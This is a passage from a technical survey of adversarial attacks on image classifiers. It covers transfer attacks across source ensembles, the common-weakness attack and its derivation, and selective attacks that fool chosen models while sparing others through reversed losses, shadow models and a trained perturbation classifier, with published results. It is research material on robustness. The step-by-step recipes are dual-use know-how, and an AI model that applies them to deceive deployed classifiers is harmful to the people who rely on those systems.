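| PGN | gradient-length penalty, averaged over nearby points | 75.7% |
| MEF | high loss even at the worst nearby points | 86.7% |

PGN did far better than momentum, but probably little of that gain came from its penalty on the gradient's length. GNP has a similar penalty without the averaging and gained much less. GRA averages nearby gradients without the penalty and came within four points of PGN. Averaging still favours flat regions indirectly, because the average loss around a sharp peak is low. MEF, which is designed to find flat regions by optimising for the worst nearby point, had the highest rate of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark.

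### Attacking several models at once

An attacker with several source models can look for a sample that fools all of them. Dong and colleagues average the models' logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities, and attack the average as if it came from one model. They tested this on Inception-v3, using three other ImageNet models as sources. With plain I-FGSM, the samples fooled Inception-v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best single source. With momentum, the samples succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single source.

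The gain suggests that several models' regions overlap in the same place. If they overlapped only in pairs, each pair in a different place, a sample that fools three models would not be especially likely to fool a fourth. How the attacker combines the models also matters. Averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses, which reached 62.7% and 63.1% without momentum.

An attack can succeed against the average loss of several models without finding a weakness they share. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used two source detectors to make digital patches that, when pasted onto a photo, stop object detectors from finding people. A patch made by attacking the two detectors' average loss looked much like the patch made for the more vulnerable detector alone. It left an average precision of 37.4% on six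 unseen detectors. Their own method produced a patch unlike either single-model patch and lowered that figure to 12.4%.

### The common-weakness argument

Chen and colleagues' method comes from an argument about where a sample should stop. It is the closest that any of this work comes to a formal statement that a sample settles near several models' centres. A centre here is a local maximum of a model's loss. (They write the attack as a minimisation, so their minima are maxima in the notation used here.)

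Let $p_i$ be the local maximum of model $i$'s loss that is nearest to the sample $x$, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian there. The gradient is zero at a maximum inside the budget, so the first term that describes how the loss falls away is quadratic:

$$L_i(x) \;\approx\; L_i(p_i) + \tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i).$$

The quadratic term is zero or negative because $p_i$ is a maximum. The attacker can try to raise the average loss over all models, including unseen ones, by looking for higher maxima or by reducing how much lower the loss is at the sample than at those maxima. Chen and colleagues set aside the first option, arguing that a network's local optima all have nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues' PGD restarts ended at almost equal losses, which supports this claim for attacks.

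The average amount lost, apart from the factor of one half, then has the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^{\top}(-H_i)(x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big],$$

where $\|H_i\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$, measures curvature. The bound separates flatness from distance. Chen and colleagues call a point a common weakness if both are small, meaning that the losses around it are flat and every model has a maximum close by.

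Suppose two models have losses along a line of $5 - \tfrac{h}{2}x^2$ and $5 - \tfrac{h}{2}(x-2)^2$, with maxima at 0 and 2. An attack on the first model alone stops at 0. If the maxima are flat, with curvature $h = 1$, the second model's loss there is 3, so it gives the true label a probability of about 5%. If they are sharper, with $h = 2.5$, its loss there is 0 and the probability is 100%. An attack that stops halfway, at 1, gives both models a loss of 4.5 when $h = 1$ and 3.75 when $h = 2.5$.

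Splitting the bound into two averages requires curvature and distance to be uncorrelated, which Chen and colleagues assume. If one model has a curvature of 9 and a squared distance of 9, and another has 1 for both, the average product is 41 but the product of the averages is only 25, so the bound fails. This could happen in practice if the models furthest from the sample also have the sharpest peaks. The expansion may also fail, because many attacks end on the edge of the budget, where the gradient need not be zero.

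### From distances to gradients

An attacker cannot easily measure the distance to each maximum, so Chen and colleagues replace it with something computable. Near $p_i$, the gradient is $g_i \approx H_i(x-p_i)$, which gives $x-p_i \approx H_i^{-1}g_i$. If $M$ is the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$ among $n$ source models, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i \|x-p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac Mn\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2 \;=\; \frac Mn\Big[\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|_2^2 - 2\sum_{i<j} g_i\cdot g_j\Big].$$

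At a maximum of the summed loss, the gradients add up to zero and only the dot products remain. Raising the dot products therefore lowers the bound on the distance.

This derivation motivates their attack but does not fully justify it. Large dot products made the updates unstable, so the attack raises the cosine similarity of the gradients instead. With two source models, however, gradients that sum to zero are equal and opposite, so their cosine similarity is −1 however close the maxima are. Seeking flatness also weakens the bound on distance, because $H_i^{-1}$ and hence $M$ grow as the curvature shrinks. On a nearly flat surface, the gradient can be small even when the maximum is far away.

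The common weakness attack (CWA) adapts sharpness-aware training, which moves a network's weights a small step towards a higher training loss before lowering the loss. An attacker wants a high loss, so CWA reverses the directions. It first moves the sample a small step that lowers the average loss, then takes one small step for each source model in turn to raise that model's loss. The total movement becomes the update. CWA computes each model's gradient at a point that the steps for earlier models have already shifted, which on average adds a small push towards places where the gradients agree.

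Chen and colleagues tested each part separately. They used six source models (four ResNets with standard training and two adversarially trained networks) and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The success rates are averages over test models not used in the attack.

| Attack on the six sources | 16 standard models | 8 adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 70% | 30% |
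| Momentum | 82% | 37% |
| Flatness step only | 84% | 36% |
| Gradient alignment only | 90% | 74% |
| Both (CWA), without momentum | 85% | 77% |

Gradient alignment accounts for most of the gain, especially on adversarially trained models. The plain attack seems to have relied mainly on the four ResNets and made little use of the two robust sources, whereas alignment made it use all six. When Chen and colleagues used only ResNets with standard training, the combined attack with momentum gained at most about five points over momentum alone on the adversarially trained models. It fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 on fewer than half of the images, compared with 52.9% for momentum alone. The source models may share weaknesses that models outside their family lack.

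Transfer also depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, even with the original six sources, none of the fifteen attacks in the comparison fooled ViT-B/16 on more than 27% of images.

### Where the samples end up

Chen and colleagues also tried to observe the maxima directly. They started from a finished adversarial example, ran an attack on each test model to find a nearby maximum, and plotted the loss along the way. The loss surfaces were flatter and the maxima closer around the CWA example than around an example made with momentum alone. This is more direct evidence about a sample's position than any success rate, but it depends on a search that may miss the nearest maximum.

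In their measurements, gradient alignment differed much less than transfer did. The average cosine between source and test model gradients was 0.024 with momentum and 0.032 with CWA. The gradients were close to perpendicular in both cases, so better alignment at the sample explains little of the large gain in transfer.

The argument must also link the source models' maxima to those of unseen models. Chen and colleagues consider a simple case in which all the models' maxima scatter around a common centre in a bell curve. In that case, averaging over more sources brings the sample nearer to the centre. If each model's maximum has an expected squared distance of 1 from the centre, a new model's maximum has an expected squared distance of 2 from one source's maximum and about 1.17 from the mean of six sources' maxima. Because this case assumes a common centre, it is not evidence that real models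 share one.

### Using the density of the data

Other attacks target features of the data, on the theory that models trained on the same data will respond to those features alike. The Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA, 2023) is a targeted attack that moves an image towards dense regions of the chosen class. Density is hard to estimate for images, so ESMA aims at examples of the class on which a model has a low loss, since these tend to lie in dense regions. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* likewise argues that models agree more where density is high.

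*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* works from the other end, by moving the image away from the distribution of its true class. Its method, the distribution-relevant attack (DRA), first fine-tunes the source model so that two gradients match:

$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x\mid y).$$

The left side is the direction that raises the model's confidence in the true label $y$, and the right side is the direction in which images of class $y$ become more common. Once they match, an ordinary attack that lowers the model's confidence also moves the image to where images of that class are rare.

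The two methods have different goals, although they seem to conflict because DRA may lead into sparse areas where models agree less. A targeted attack has to make every model give the same wrong label, while an untargeted one only has to make each model stop giving the right one. Leaving a dense region does not guarantee that even an untargeted attack succeeds. Suppose one class centres on 0 and another on 4, with the boundary at 2. An image at −0.5 that moves away from its class centre goes left, away from the boundary, so every model with a boundary near 2 still classifies it correctly.

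In the benchmark, DRA fooled the seven standard test models 88.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.3% for momentum alone. It also fooled the adversarially trained model 70.8% of the time, while most other attacks succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. These results fit the density explanation, but fine-tuning also changes the source model in other ways, and the gain may come from smoother gradients.

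### The 2026 rankings

OPS had the highest overall average in the February 2026 benchmark, and DRA came second. OPS computes gradients through many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the input. With samples made on a single ResNet-50, it reached 96.5% on the seven standard test models and 90.6% on the hardest of them, a vision transformer.

Wang and colleagues warn that such rankings do not show steady progress from older attacks to newer ones. Several later gradient-based attacks did no better than the older VMI-FGSM, apparently because their designers had compared them with weak baselines. Designers of input-transformation attacks often compared them with gradient-based attacks, although an attacker can combine the two. Some published tests also use images with fractional pixel values, which an attacker could not save in an ordinary image file.

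Differences in computation also make comparisons between attacks unfair. Chen and colleagues count ten gradient computations per source model for a ten-step momentum attack, 20 for CWA and 200 for VMI-FGSM. An attack that averages many gradients may lead partly because it uses more computation.

Rankings can also reverse when the source models change. When the sources were four convolutional networks with standard training, CWA averaged 59.7% overall in the benchmark, below the 66.8% for a plain ensemble. On the vision transformer, CWA reached 23.9% and the plain ensemble 32.2%. Wang and colleagues write that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients beat plain averaging, but their table does not show this for CWA. LGV also scored below the plain ensemble, at 58.8%, but the comparison may be unequal. LGV fooled Inception-v3 on only 80.6% of images, while the plain ensemble,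 which had that network among its sources, fooled it on 99.5%.

### Whether updates converge by themselves

In the benchmark, OPS and I-FGSM used the same source model and the same budget, but OPS had an average success rate of 96.5% on the seven test models and I-FGSM had 19.6%. Like PGD in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, I-FGSM usually missed a shared region that was within reach, so updates do not generally drift into such regions. They follow the source model's gradient towards a maximum of its loss, and high transfer between dissimilar models usually depends on techniques that keep the attack from relying on details of that one loss surface.

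Plain updates can produce examples that transfer when the models are closely related. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, five ordinary steps on VGG-13 gave examples that fooled VGG-16 90.7% of the time but ResNet-101 only 10.8% of the time. Even at the higher rate, the samples need not be near a common centre, because an example transfers as soon as it crosses the second model's boundary, however far it is from that model's maximum.

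## How a sample is pushed away from other models' regions

An ordinary attack uses only the source model, so any effect on a second model is incidental. If the perturbation budget is small, an attacker who wants to fool only the source model may not need to do anything extra. For a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that a sizable share of the successful small perturbations were adversarial bugs, which hardly transfer. Larger perturbations mostly manipulated non-robust features, which other models tend to use as well, so an attacker with a larger budget is more likely to need a way to avoid fooling the second model.

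### The reversed loss

In their 2020 paper on selective attacks, Wang and colleagues add up the losses of the attacked models and subtract those of the protected models:

$$L^*(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attacked}}\lambda_i\,L_i(x)\;-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{protected}}\lambda_j\,L_j(x).$$

The attacker tries to maximize this total while keeping the sample within the budget. Each $\lambda$ is a positive coefficient that sets the weight of one model's term.

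For each model, they use a loss that differs slightly from cross-entropy. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$ and $p$ is the probability it gives to the true label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_{k\neq y} e^{z_k} = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This loss is zero when $p$ is 50% and negative when $p$ is higher, so a model with a negative loss always answers correctly. The loss has no lower limit, unlike cross-entropy, which never falls below zero.

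Maximising the total doesn't guarantee a sample that misleads the attacked models and hardly affects the protected ones, because a good result on one model can make up for a bad result on another. Wang and colleagues write that it does guarantee this. But with one attacked and one protected model, both with a coefficient of 1, a loss of 3 on the attacked model and −3 on the protected one gives a total of 6. Losses of −1 and −7 give the same total, although both models are then right and the attack has failed. The attacker therefore has to check the finished sample and may have to change the coefficients.

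They maximise the total with the basic iterative method, another name for I-FGSM. In each iteration, the attacker:

1. runs the current sample through every model and computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels;
2. multiplies each gradient by its coefficient, adds those of the attacked models and subtracts those of the protected models;
3. takes a small signed step and clips it to the budget, as in any I-FGSM attack.

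The two toy models with three pixels show what the subtraction does. The attacked model has the score $3x_1-2x_2+x_3$, the protected model has the score $2x_1-3x_2-x_3+1.7$, and both are right at $(0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)$. The budget is 0.15, and a plain attack that uses all of it fools both. Suppose that the attacker uses cross-entropy, steps of 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.73 on the protected model. The first iteration gives

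$$\underbrace{(-1.00,\ 0.66,\ -0.33)}_{\text{attacked}} - 0.73\,\underbrace{(-0.76,\ 1.13,\ 0.38)}_{\text{protected}} \approx (-0.44,\ -0.16,\ -0.61),$$

so all three pixels go down. A plain attack would have raised the second pixel, to which the protected model is more sensitive. The first and third pixels keep falling until they reach the edge of the budget. The second falls for nine steps, then rises, and from the 25th step on it alternates between 0.67 and 0.68. At both values the attacked model is wrong and the protected model is right.

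The result depends heavily on the coefficient. With 0.7 the attack fools both models, and with 0.8 it fools neither. With the loss that Wang and colleagues use, no coefficient works in this example if the attack runs to the end of its budget. The gradient of that loss is constant for a linear model, so each pixel either moves to one edge of its allowed range or stays where it is. In deep networks the gradient changes as the sample moves, which gives the attack more chances to settle between those extremes. The attacker can also check the sample after every step, since even the plain attack briefly fools only one model here, when each pixel has moved by 0.12.

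### The centre as a geometric reading

Wang and colleagues describe their method in terms of losses and never mention centres. The other formulations of selective attacks described below don't mention them either. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows in what sense the reversed loss pushes a sample away from a centre.

Let $c$ be a centre of the protected model's adversarial region, here meaning a local maximum of its loss inside the budget. Let $K$ be the Hessian at $c$ with its sign reversed. The quadratic approximation from the common-weakness argument gives, near $c$,

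$$L(x)\approx L(c)-\tfrac12\,(x-c)^{\top}K\,(x-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\big(-L(x)\big)\approx K\,(x-c).$$

The vector $x-c$ points from the centre to the sample. Its dot product with the gradient of the reversed loss is $(x-c)^{\top}K(x-c)$, which is zero or positive because $c$ is a maximum. The gradient therefore never points back towards the centre.

In the earlier example for the common weakness attack, two models have the losses $5-\tfrac12x^2$ and $5-\tfrac12(x-2)^2$ along a line, with centres at 0 and 2. An attack on the first model alone stops at 0 and fools both. To protect the second model, the attacker can subtract a third of its loss, which moves the maximum of the total to −1. There the second model gives the true label a probability of 61%, and the first gives it 1%. The sample has moved past the attacked model's centre, away from the protected model's. With a coefficient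 of 1 or more, the total keeps rising to the left, so the sample moves until it reaches the edge of the budget.

This reading has limits. The push is zero at the centre and weak close to it, so a sample that starts there may stay. The gradient also favours the directions in which the loss falls fastest, which may be far from straight outwards. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient can even reduce the straight-line distance to the centre. For example, if

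$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&-7\\-7&25\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad x-c=(3,1),$$

the gradient of the reversed loss is $(-1,4)$. A small signed step lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by the same amount, which lowers the protected model's loss but brings the sample closer to $c$.

The approximation also holds only near a centre, while an attack normally starts from an image that the protected model classifies correctly. At that point, the reversed loss keeps the true label likely. It pushes the sample away from a centre only if the attack moves the sample into the protected model's region. A sample just outside that region is as good as one far away, so the attack doesn't need to get far from the centre.

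### What protection costs

The two linear classifiers from the theory of overlap show how much larger a perturbation has to be to protect a model. Their weight vectors $u$ (attacked) and $v$ (protected) have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, and both classifiers start with a margin of 1. With the loss of Wang and colleagues and straight-line steps, the update direction is $d=-u+\lambda v$. It changes the two margins at the rates

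$$v\cdot d=\lambda-\cos\theta, \qquad u\cdot d=-1+\lambda\cos\theta.$$

If $\lambda=\cos\theta$, the protected model's margin doesn't change. The attacked model's margin falls at the rate $\sin^2\theta$, and $d$ has length $\sin\theta$, so each unit of distance lowers the margin by $\sin\theta$. The attacker has to move $1/\sin\theta$ to reach the attacked model's boundary, compared with 1 for a plain attack.

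| Angle between the models | Shortest step that fools both | Fool one, other margin unchanged ($\lambda=\cos\theta$) | Fool one with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 30° | 1.04 | 2.00 | 3.86 |
| 10° | 1.00 | 5.76 | 11.47 |

When two models are less than 60° apart, fooling both takes a smaller perturbation than fooling one and leaving the other's margin unchanged. A coefficient of 1 requires an even larger perturbation because it raises the protected model's margin, which the attacker doesn't need.

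The attacker also doesn't need to keep the second model's margin unchanged. If the two margins are equal, a plain attack that stops just past the first model's boundary fools only that model, at any angle above zero. Protecting the second margin starts to matter when the attacker wants to go further past the boundary, for instance so that small changes to the sample don't undo the attack. Suppose the angle is 60°, both margins start at 1, and the attacker wants to lower the first to −2. A plain attack has length 3 and lowers the second margin to −0.5, so it fools both models. Keeping the second margin at 1 takes a length of 3.46. Letting it fall almost to zero takes a length of 3.06, only 2% more than the plain attack, with a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

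*Attack Some while Protecting Others* (Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem exactly for any number of linear classifiers. The classifiers predict different things from the same input, such as a person's age and gender from one photo, but the geometry is the same. The method finds the smallest change that puts the input on the wrong side of every attacked boundary and the right side of every protected one. If size is measured by the largest change to any pixel, or by the sum of the absolute changes, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. If size is measured by the sum of squares, the best perturbation is a weighted sum of the attacked classifiers' weight vectors minus a weighted sum of the protected classifiers', with signs set by the labels. The reversed loss gives the same form, but here the optimization finds the coefficients. The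 coefficient is zero for any protected classifier that would stay correct without protection.

Belavadi and colleagues also point out that if the models rely on completely separate features, which corresponds to an angle of 90°, attacking one doesn't affect the others. At the other extreme, an angle of 0°, the models depend on each other completely and a selective attack is impossible.

### Several protected models

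With several protected linear models, the attacker can keep all their margins unchanged by removing from $u$ every part that lies along any combination of their weight vectors. The coefficients have to satisfy

$$v_j\cdot\Big(u-\sum_k \lambda_k v_k\Big)=0 \quad\text{for every protected model } j.$$

If $r$ is the length of what remains of $u$, the attacker must move a distance of $1/r$. Suppose the protected models' weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and each is 60° from the attacked model's. Each protected model then removes a quarter of $u$'s squared length, so the required distance is 1.15 for one protected model, 1.41 for two and 2 for three. With four, nothing remains, and no perturbation can fool the attacked model without changing at least one of the other margins. A selective attack is still possible, because a plain step just past the attacked model's boundary halves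 the four protected margins but leaves them all positive.

The equations also show that an attacker shouldn't simply give every protected model the same coefficient. Two nearly identical protected models at 60° need a total coefficient of about 0.5 between them. If each gets 0.5, the total is 1, and the attack has to move the sample almost twice as far as necessary.

In a deep network the gradients change at every step, and so do the best coefficients. Belavadi and colleagues describe a small optimization problem that would find a direction helping every goal at once, but they use fixed coefficients for simplicity.

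These estimates may be too optimistic for real networks, because two models can have perpendicular gradients at the starting point and still have boundaries that nearly coincide. The earlier pair of curved toy models is an example. Even in the best direction, up and to the left, the gap in which only the first model is wrong is just 0.07 wide, so no sample can go deep into the first model's region without fooling the second. ImageNet models also have nearly perpendicular gradients, which suggests that protecting one of them should require almost no extra perturbation. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of different models are close together in many directions, so a selective sample may have to land in a narrow strip.

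### Other ways to write the protective term

For deep networks, Belavadi and colleagues protect a binary classifier by flipping the label used in its loss. The attacker raises the loss as if the wrong answer were the true one, which makes the right answer more likely. The reversed loss also favors the right answer, but the strength of the two terms varies differently with $p$, the probability the model gives the true label. The table shows how strongly each term raises the score of a two-class model.

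| Protective term | Strength | At $p=5\%$ | At $p=95\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, reversed | $1-p$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Loss of Wang and colleagues, reversed | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy on the flipped label | $p$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Reversed cross-entropy has the strongest effect when the protected model is wrong and almost none once the model is confidently correct. The flipped-label term, by contrast, keeps raising the confidence of a model that is already correct, which may be why some of the protected classifiers ended up more accurate than before the attack. But once the attack has fooled a protected model, this term does little to restore the correct prediction.

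With more than two classes, flipping a label requires choosing among several wrong ones. Belavadi and colleagues choose the label whose loss differs most from that of the true label. For an image that the model classifies correctly, this is the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Lowering that label's probability does not directly prevent the model's most likely mistake. The reversed loss raises the probability of the true label, and once that exceeds 50%, no wrong label can have a higher probability.

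An attacker could also find a centre $c$ of the protected model's region and reward distance from it by adding a term such as $\mu\|x-c\|^2$ to the attacked model's loss. This explicit repulsion always pushes the sample directly away from $c$, regardless of the protected model's answers. Suppose a protected model is correct between −1 and 1, but answers "dog" for everything above 1 and "fox" for everything below −1. The repulsion would push a sample at 1.5 away from a centre at 2, through the correct interval and into "fox", because the push gets stronger with distance. The reversed loss would hold the sample back as the true label became less likely. Repulsion also requires the attacker to find the centres first, and one region can have many.

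Researchers have used repulsion for related purposes. *UniReFP* (2026) makes fingerprints, which are images that help an owner recognise copies of a model by how the copies respond to them. Its objective rewards fingerprints from the same group for getting dissimilar responses from other classifiers, and it samples a new set of these classifiers at every iteration. Sampling would also help a selective attacker with many models to protect, since each step would need gradients from only a few of them. However, the method pushes the responses apart without requiring the other classifiers to classify the images correctly. *AnchorRep* (2026) defends against transferred attacks by applying repulsion to a language model's internal representations rather than to a sample. It needs extra losses to keep the model's ordinary answers from getting worse.

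### A separate label for each model

Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, define a more general problem. The attacker assigns a label $u_i$ to each of $N$ models and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces all of them:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f_i(x+\delta)=u_i \ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

In the special case that Khan and colleagues call selective fooling, the attacked models all get the same wrong label and the protected models get the true one. The attacker can also give each attacked model a different wrong label. The problem has a solution only if the models disagree in exactly the chosen way on some input. Khan and colleagues call this a very strong assumption about how much equivalent models differ in the way they process inputs, and their experiments test it.

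Since the exact problem is hard to solve for deep networks, they use gradient descent on a substitute cost,

$$J(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\,p_i(x)-e_{u_i}\big\|^2,$$

where $p_i(x)$ lists the probabilities that model $i$ gives to all the labels, and $e_{u_i}$ has a 1 for the assigned label and 0 for every other. Each iteration therefore pulls every model's output towards its own label.

Unlike the total of Wang and colleagues, this cost does not let extra confidence in one model make up for failure on another. An attacked model that still gives the true label a probability of 1 adds 2 to the cost, and no other model's term can be negative. The attacker can stop once $J$ falls below 0.5. Any model that ranks another label above its assigned one adds at least 0.5, so below that value every model must be giving its assigned label.

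The squared cost also has a drawback, because its gradient nearly vanishes when a model is confident, even in a label the attacker doesn't want. For a two-class model that gives the assigned label a probability of 0.1%, the gradient with respect to the score is about 0.004, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy. Khan and colleagues use the squared cost in a modified Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small perturbations over up to 10,000 iterations. Their modified FGSM, which runs for at most 30 iterations, uses cross-entropy instead. Its terms for the protected models are the same as reversed cross-entropy with a coefficient of 1. Only the terms for the attacked models differ, because they push those models toward a chosen label.

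When Khan and colleagues divided four classifiers into attacked and protected ones, they found that fooling more classifiers took a smaller perturbation on average. They suggest this is because their searches did not find the smallest perturbations. The two-classifier example offers another explanation. When models are similar, an attacker can fool all of them by perturbing the sample in a direction they share. To fool only one, the attacker has to use the smaller differences between them, which can take a larger perturbation.

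### Shadow models for the grey-box case

All these methods need the gradients of the protected models, which a grey-box attacker can't compute. Wang and colleagues have this attacker train a shadow model, a copy made with the same algorithm and settings. The attacker then uses the shadow model's loss in the objective instead of the protected model's. If the attacker has the weights of some models, it uses those models in the objective directly. It then submits the finished sample to the real models.

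The attacker can train the copy on the same or similar data, or send the real model many inputs and train the copy to reproduce its confidence scores. If the attacker knows only the protected model's family, they can use other models from that family instead, such as VGG-11, VGG-19 or both in place of VGG-16.

The method works only if samples that the copy classifies correctly are also classified correctly by the protected model. In the linear example, suppose the copy's weight vector is at an angle $\varphi$ from the protected model's. A perturbation of length $\ell$ that doesn't change the copy's margin can still change the protected model's by up to $\ell\sin\varphi$. For example, suppose the weight vectors of the attacked and protected models are 60° apart, the copy's is 20° from the protected model's and 80° from the attacked model's, and all three margins start at 1. The attacker needs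 a perturbation of length 3.05 to lower the attacked model's margin to −2 without changing the copy's. This perturbation lowers the protected model's margin to −0.04, so the protected model narrowly misclassifies the sample. If the attacker stops at the attacked model's boundary, the protected model keeps a margin of 0.65. Errors in the copy therefore matter more as the perturbation grows.

Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best when the copy is close to the protected model and the attacked model is very different from both. If the attacked and protected models were trained with the same recipe, a copy trained the same way resembles both about equally, so protecting the copy does little to distinguish the model to protect from the model to attack.

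The shadow models in their experiments may be better copies of the protected model than a real attacker could make. To create a shadow with the same design, they reset the weights of the last layer and retrained the model for 100 epochs. This description suggests that the other layers started from the protected model's own weights, which would have given the shadow an advantage. A grey-box attacker would have the same advantage only if the protected model was built from a public network that the attacker could also use.

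*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sine relation for the reverse purpose, which is to let one authorised model read an image correctly while every other model fails. The method takes the matrix $W$ of the authorised model's first layer and finds the input directions that the layer barely responds to, those that $W$ scales by at most a small threshold $\tau$. It then adds a random combination $\delta$ of these directions to the image. This changes the first layer's output by at most $\tau\|\delta\|$, so the authorised model is barely affected. Another model's first layer usually responds to different directions, so the same change disrupts that model.

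This protects one model against a change aimed at all the others, and the attacker does not need to know anything about those other models. But the perturbation is large and deliberately makes the image unreadable to people, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. An attacker who wants to fool only some models with a small perturbation has far less freedom.

### A classifier of perturbations for the black-box case

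A black-box attacker can't build a faithful shadow model. If the attacker can send queries to both models, the simplest approach is to build ordinary adversarial examples on some other model and try them until one fools only the attacked model. Wang and colleagues propose training a classifier to make this search more efficient:

1. The attacker takes a model for the same task whose weights are available, and builds a large number of adversarial examples on it.
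2. The attacker sends each example to the attacked and the protected model and records the outcome: it fools both, only the attacked model, only the protected model, or neither.
3. After discarding examples until all four groups are equally large, the attacker trains a network to predict the group from the perturbation alone, without the image.
4. For a new image $x$, the attacker builds a perturbation $\delta$ on the available model. If the classifier puts $\delta$ in the "only the attacked model" group, the sample is ready to try.
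5. Otherwise, the attacker treats $\delta$ itself as an input and attacks the classifier, looking for a small second perturbation $\delta'$ that moves its prediction into that group. The new sample is $x+\delta+\delta'$.
6. The attacker sends the sample to both models to check it and starts again if it fails.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 classifier for each class of image, and these classifiers predicted the group correctly for 91% to 92% of new perturbations. A single classifier for all classes was right for 75% to 79%, and guessing would be right for 25%. Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that perturbations have recognisable characteristics that determine which models they fool, and relate these characteristics to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. The result is consistent with Katzir and Elovici's doubts about predicting single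 examples, because here the attacker has already tested thousands of similar examples on the same models.

The fifth step is less reliable than the third because the attacker is building an adversarial example against the classifier, which is itself a neural network. The small second perturbation may change the classifier's answer without changing how the two real models respond, which is what the answer is supposed to describe. The classifier's high accuracy on ordinary perturbations is little evidence of its accuracy on perturbations designed to fool it, so the final check is essential.

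Whether the classifier saves queries depends on how many samples the attacker needs. If one ordinary example in ten is selective, trial and error takes ten attempts on average per selective sample, so an attacker who wants only a few has no reason to collect a large training set first. The training set also becomes harder to collect as the number of models grows. With $n$ models there are $2^n$ outcomes, so five models need 32 groups and ten need 1,024, and the attacker has to find enough examples for every group, including the rarest.

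## Experiments on selective attacks

*Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* (2017), an early experiment on selective attacks, altered MNIST digits so that an enemy classifier would misread them and a friendly one would not. The enemy misread every digit while the friend still read them all correctly, whether the attack aimed at a chosen label or any wrong one. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, reported the same result on CIFAR-10. The distortion there was 49.02 for a chosen label and 27.61 for any wrong label, compared with 2.18 and 1.54 on MNIST. CIFAR-10 images are in colour and have about four times as many values, so these figures don't show how much harder it is to protect a model on photographs.

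Results on faces were weaker. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) attacked FaceNet, a face recognition network, using photos from the VGGFace2 and Labeled Faces in the Wild collections. The enemy system was wrong 92.2% of the time and the friendly one was right 91.4% of the time. These are separate rates, so the share of samples that fooled only the enemy system could be anywhere from 83.6% to 91.4%.

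High accuracy for the friend, the model an attack is meant to spare, is hard to interpret without knowing that model's accuracy under an ordinary attack. For example, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), attacks on image-safety classifiers fooled the source model 75.6% to 85.9% of the time but other classifiers only 0.7% to 3.7%, apparently because the classifiers used different image encoders.

### With the weights of both models

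In their 2020 paper on selective attacks, Wang and colleagues ran each attack with and without the reversed loss. They let each pixel change by up to 32 brightness levels, twice the usual 16, so that ordinary adversarial examples would transfer more. The table gives some of their white-box results, with the figure for the plain attack first in each cell and the figure for the selective attack second.

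| Data | Attacked model | How often it was fooled | Protected model | How often it was fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 99.61% → 99.55% | VGG16 | 74.78% → 1.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 98.51% → 97.86% | ResNet50 | 77.54% → 2.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 97.98% → 93.99% | ResNet50 | 43.18% → 0.17% |
| | | | and DenseNet121 | 46.13% → 0.14% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 99.87% → 99.63% | VGG16 | 50.28% → 0.58% |
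| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 99.92% → 99.75% | ResNet50 | 52.83% → 0.28% |
| | | | and VGG16 | 51.42% → 0.04% |

Protecting one model reduces attack success very little. Protecting two at once reduced it by four percentage points in the VGG16 experiment on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing in the DenseNet121 experiment on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues note that protection worked better on ImageNet, and suggest that larger images give the attacker more room to search. How often plain examples transferred in the first place may matter more. On CIFAR-10, plain examples made on VGG16 fooled the other two models less than half the time, and the selective versions fooled them about as rarely as on ImageNet. The protected models did worst when plain examples had transferred 75% to 80% of the time.

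Adversarial training did not prevent selective attacks either. Wang and colleagues made samples to fool adversarially trained models but not standard models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the samples fooled the adversarially trained models at least 98.3% of the time and the standard ones at most 0.41%. On ImageNet, they fooled the standard models just as rarely, but success against the adversarially trained VGG16 fell from 97.3% to 73.0%. The paper does not report the reverse case, fooling a standard model but not a robust one. That may be easier, since plain attacks on the standard ResNet-50 in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* almost never fooled the robust one.

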